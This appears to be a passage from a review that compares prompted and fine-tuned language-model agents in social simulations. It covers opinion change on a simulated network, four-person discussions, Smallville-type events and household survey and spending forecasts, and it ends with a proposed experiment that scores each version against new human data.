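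For every model, researchers would then compare how far its average forecast is from the human effect with how much its forecasts vary between wordings. Suppose a fine reduces rule-breaking among people by 12 points. If four wordings produce forecasts of −14, −12, −11 and −10, any one of them would have been enough for a useful answer. If they produce −40, −20, 0 and +12, the average is still −12, but a researcher who ran only one version could have advised the village either to adopt the fine or to avoid it, depending on the wording.

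## What fine-tuning changes when the same task is run both ways

To find out what fine-tuning adds, researchers have to run a model on a task with a prompt alone, train it on human data, and run it on the same task again. If they also change the personas or the rules, they can't tell which change caused any difference in the results. Few comparisons come close to this standard, and most use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the leading chatbots.

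### Twenty-five types of user

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues made one such comparison as part of 595 runs of a simulated social network. Each run has 64 to 4,096 agents and lasts 2,500 steps. At each step, nine agents read a recent thread and a tenth writes a post or a reply. Every 250 steps, every agent gets a question with two possible answers, such as whether it should be legal to train AI on copyrighted material.

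The team fine-tuned its models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Most of a model's weights are in large tables. For a table *W*, an adapter consists of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *B* × *A* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows contain 128,000 in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. Because adapters are so small, a researcher can store one model and a separate adapter for each type of agent.

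The team defined the types by representing each real user as a list of numbers based on what the user had posted, liked and shared, then grouping similar users into 25 clusters. It trained one adapter on each cluster. For the comparison, it ran Qwen2.5-7B, a post-trained model, 151 times with these adapters and 72 times without them. Agents without adapters had a short prompt and a persona, such as a White man from New Jersey aged 45 to 54.

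| Average over runs | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents who changed their answer between surveys | 0.057 | 0.210 |
| Share of those changes that were towards the majority answer | 0.275 | 0.505 |
| Change in the share giving the most popular answer, start to finish | +0.004 | −0.055 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that separates AI threads from human ones | 99.99% | 95.3% |

At the start, all the prompted agents gave the same answer to two of the three survey questions, and about 91 per cent gave the same answer to the third. The survey method probably contributed to this agreement, because the program records each agent's most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. If every agent has a 60 per cent chance of answering yes, the survey records a unanimous yes. The program recorded the fine-tuned agents' answers in the same way, but the adapters made the most likely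 answer differ between agents.

The prompted agents also had far less information. Their personas contained a few census facts, whereas the adapters had learned from real users' activity. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary, because agents with a real user's posts in their prompts might have disagreed just as much.

### Lively or realistic

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues have no human figures for these opinion measures, and they warn that without such figures neither version can be called more realistic. They add that other simulators, such as OASIS, have produced convincing changes of opinion without fine-tuning, and suggest that their own runs may have been too short to produce them.

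The rise in majority-following is less informative than it looks. With only two answers available, an agent that changes its answer must move either towards the majority or away from it:

In a village of 100 agents, 85 answer yes and 15 answer no. If ten switch in each direction, half of the switches are towards the majority, and the split stays at 85 to 15. If all 100 start by answering yes, the first agents to switch can only move away from the majority.

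Any stable split produces a rate of about one-half, even if the agents ignore one another. The rate among prompted agents may likewise be low because they started out nearly unanimous.

The fine-tuned agents may change their minds too easily. The team estimates that 2,500 messages among 1,024 agents correspond to about 75 hours on a real network, so the surveys are about seven and a half hours apart. In runs of that size, 16 per cent of the fine-tuned Qwen agents changed their answer between consecutive surveys. In Park and colleagues' interview study, people changed about 19 per cent of their answers to the General Social Survey over two weeks. The questions differ, but the agents' opinions look considerably less stable than people's.

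Other design choices mattered at least as much as fine-tuning. Over a run, the share of fine-tuned Qwen agents giving the most popular answer fell by 0.107 when they could not see their own earlier survey answers and by 0.004 when they could. This difference is larger than the one between prompted and fine-tuned agents. Option order also affected the fine-tuned models. When asked to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, they gave Trump an average probability of 48 per cent with his name first and 15 per cent with hers first.

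### Discussions that people also had

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of agent with people. They recruited Americans to discuss contested claims (for example, that euthanasia can be justified) and kept the records of 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated the claim from 1 to 6, met the other three one at a time to exchange posts and chat for four minutes, and then rated it again.

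The team built an agent for every participant from their demographics, first rating, reasons and first post. The agents then held the discussion on their own in groups of four. One version used Llama-3.1-8B with only a prompt. The other used the same model fine-tuned on what people in other groups had written at each point in their discussions.

The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A negative figure means that opinions converged. For scale, if four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the last moves to 5, the standard deviation falls by about 0.3.

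| | People | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

The public figures for people and prompted agents have standard errors of about 0.15, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The private ratings differ more clearly. Prompted agents converged more than three times as much as people did, and fine-tuned agents converged slightly less than people did.

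People also moved towards their partners' opinions, but the prompted agents did so too readily. In one discussion, a participant who thought that billionaires owned and biased the mainstream news still thought so at the end. That person's prompted agent said it had changed its mind and went from 1 to 6, while the fine-tuned agent stayed at 1. Fine-tuning produced similar improvements in Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B, and on 32 topics left out of the training data.

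These results are the best evidence that fine-tuning can improve how agents respond to one another as well as how they write. They also show why liveliness is a poor standard. Fine-tuning made opinions less stable in the simulated social network, but it made agents in these discussions hold their opinions more firmly, which was the more human response.

Chuang and colleagues still found larger errors when agents responded to other agents' messages than when they responded to messages written by people. The new topics were also a limited test of generalisation, because the training and test groups followed the same procedure and came from the same recruitment website. The study can't show how the agents would behave if, for example, people had to reach a joint decision.

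### Choosing the competent option

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small models, before and after training, with GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025. Each model ran Smallville-type agents, which have memories, reflections and plans. To create the training data, eight software engineers controlled two or three agents at a time through 30 social events. At each decision, they picked the best of three options that GPT-4o had written or wrote their own.

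The team first trained the models to produce the chosen options, then to prefer them to the rejected ones. It tested the models on ten new events, where two language models scored the agents from 1 to 5 on five measures, such as whether they were in the right place at the right time. These are the averages over the five measures:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.82 | 2.68 |
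| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.04 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.19 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.96 | Not trained |
| Agents under the engineers' control | 3.19 | Not applicable |

Training closed much of the gap between the small models and GPT-5.2, but none of them overtook it on average. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges, which may have helped it. In one event, an agent named Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and nobody came. After training, she told others about it and most of the participants attended.

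That makes for a better-run event, but perhaps not a more realistic one. Gao and colleagues had the engineers judge whether an option was feasible and would advance the agent's goal, not whether a person would choose it. In Smallville, some agents said they were interested in the Valentine's Day party and then failed to go, as people often do. Training for competence would tend to remove such lapses. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also trained for competence, rewarding agents for correctly inferring other players' hidden roles, which people often get wrong.

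### Training without a gain

Fine-tuning does not always help agents stay in character. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue, each with a Myers-Briggs personality label. The original and fine-tuned models then acted out three scenes with a personality type in the prompt, including a supermarket argument over a neighbour not wearing a face mask. Three language models tried to identify the speakers' types from 225 dialogues per version. Fine-tuning did not make the types easier to identify, but it did make the Qwen models' wording more varied.

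This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The judges often disagreed about a speaker's type, so they could have missed a real improvement. The training labels were also doubtful, because a classifier had assigned the labels for the dialogues and personality researchers question the reliability of the Myers-Briggs test. Only about 13 per cent of the training data was dialogue, so the models saw few examples of two people responding to each other.

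Ziems and colleagues asked whether larger models have an advantage once all the models have trained on human behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments behind Centaur. They then tested the models on the five tasks where scale had seemed to help least. The larger models did significantly better only on the study of patience among students in Arizona. They also did better on two other tasks where scale had helped before fine-tuning, so there was enough training data to reveal an advantage on some tasks.

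The team infers that the original models were unfamiliar with people like the Arizona students, and that fine-tuning corrected this. For three of the other four tasks, it thinks people use mental shortcuts that models don't acquire just by getting larger. In the fourth, people learn related tasks that may need different strategies, and the team treats the result as noise because accuracy did not rise steadily with size. However, the experiment compared models of different sizes, so fine-tuning could have worked even where larger models had no advantage. Small and large models could both have improved until the remaining error was mostly random variation in people's choices, as Oh and Gobet's results suggest for Psych-101 as a whole.

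### A small model against GPT-6 Astra

The most striking result in favour of fine-tuning is in *S²-MAS*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong. They trained a model with only 421 million parameters on 2.9 million survey answers and household facts, mostly about money. They gave this model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same descriptions of 500 groups of survey respondents and asked both to answer 14,441 questions on the respondents' behalf. The small model answered 74.7 per cent correctly and Astra 69.3 per cent.

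The small model had a large advantage because its training data excluded the test respondents but included the test questions. The data probably contained thousands of other people's answers to each question. If 80 per cent of villagers keep their savings in cash, a model that has learned this will answer "cash" for Ines unless her profile points strongly to something else, whereas Astra has to estimate how common cash is. On the full test of 240,458 answers, always giving the most common training answer, regardless of the respondent, was right 71.8 per cent of the time. The small model beat this rule by 2.8 points.

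The F1 measure reduces the reward for guessing common answers. For each possible answer, it combines how often a model is right when it predicts that answer with how often it predicts that answer for the people who gave it. Li and colleagues averaged F1 over the answers to each question, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. The small model scored 37.3 and Astra 36.2. On the full test, Clef Flash, a general model with 9 billion parameters, did about as well as the small model on F1, although its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower.

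The team also ran Astra at a low reasoning setting and had it return a single choice with no explanation. A fairer test would include the answer shares for each question in Astra's prompt and let it reason for longer. If Astra then matched the small model, fine-tuning would have given the small model only those shares.

### Outside the training data

Fine-tuning can change a simulation's style, its variety and how closely it matches a particular population. A village using a simulation to consider a new fine also needs to know whether fine-tuned agents respond realistically to conditions absent from their training data. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning helped much less with entirely new experiments than with new conditions in experiments the model had been trained on.

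Li and colleagues used their trained models to predict how households would react to such changes, with some strange results. In one simulation, 12 million artificial households could postpone a large purchase or borrow to pay for it. The team raised both the price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. All 2.4 million households with a decision-maker aged 65 or over postponed the purchase at both levels. In a smaller version, raising the price and the limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

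Another test concerned China's income-tax cut of October 2018. The team fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on survey answers and had it choose monthly spending for 1,060 real households, with and without the cut. Its average error in forecasting annual spending was 3.4 per cent lower than that of a model of perfectly rational households, and 2.1 per cent lower than that of a forecast that spending would not change.

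The tax cut gave the average household an extra 221 yuan over the rest of the year, but with the fine-tuned model, simulated spending fell by 904 yuan. With a smaller fine-tuned model, it rose by 503 yuan, more than twice the gain. There is no reliable estimate of how the cut affected these households' actual spending. Those that stood to gain more increased their spending less than others, but they may have differed in other ways. Still, it is hard to believe that a tax cut would make people reduce their spending by four times what they gained.

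A model can therefore forecast the level of spending fairly well and still respond implausibly to a change. These tests included no prompted frontier model, so they don't show that prompting would work better. The households also made their choices separately, so even 12 million of them provide no evidence about how agents respond to one another.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet run a prompted frontier model and a fine-tuned model in the same simulation and scored both against new data from people. Gao and colleagues came closest, but they took their human benchmark from people who steered agents in the same way as in the training data.

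Such an experiment could use records of groups sharing a limited water supply. Each of three comparisons would answer a separate question:

| Version | Compared with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Open model with a persona | Same model with the records in its prompt | How much do the data help? |
| Open model with the records in its prompt | Same model after fine-tuning on the records | Does changing the weights add anything? |
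| Fine-tuned open model | Frontier model with the records in its prompt | Does a stronger model make fine-tuning unnecessary? |

The researchers would register every version's predictions and then recruit new groups of people. Half of these groups would play under the old rules and half with a fine that appears nowhere in the records. The results might look like this:

| Share of households that break the limit | Without the fine | With the fine | Change |
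|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 28% | −12 |
| Fine-tuned open model | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| Prompted frontier model | 25% | 13% | −12 |

Here the fine-tuned model describes the existing village perfectly, but only the prompted model predicts the effect of the fine. Anyone who tested the models only without the fine would have chosen the wrong one for the village's decision.
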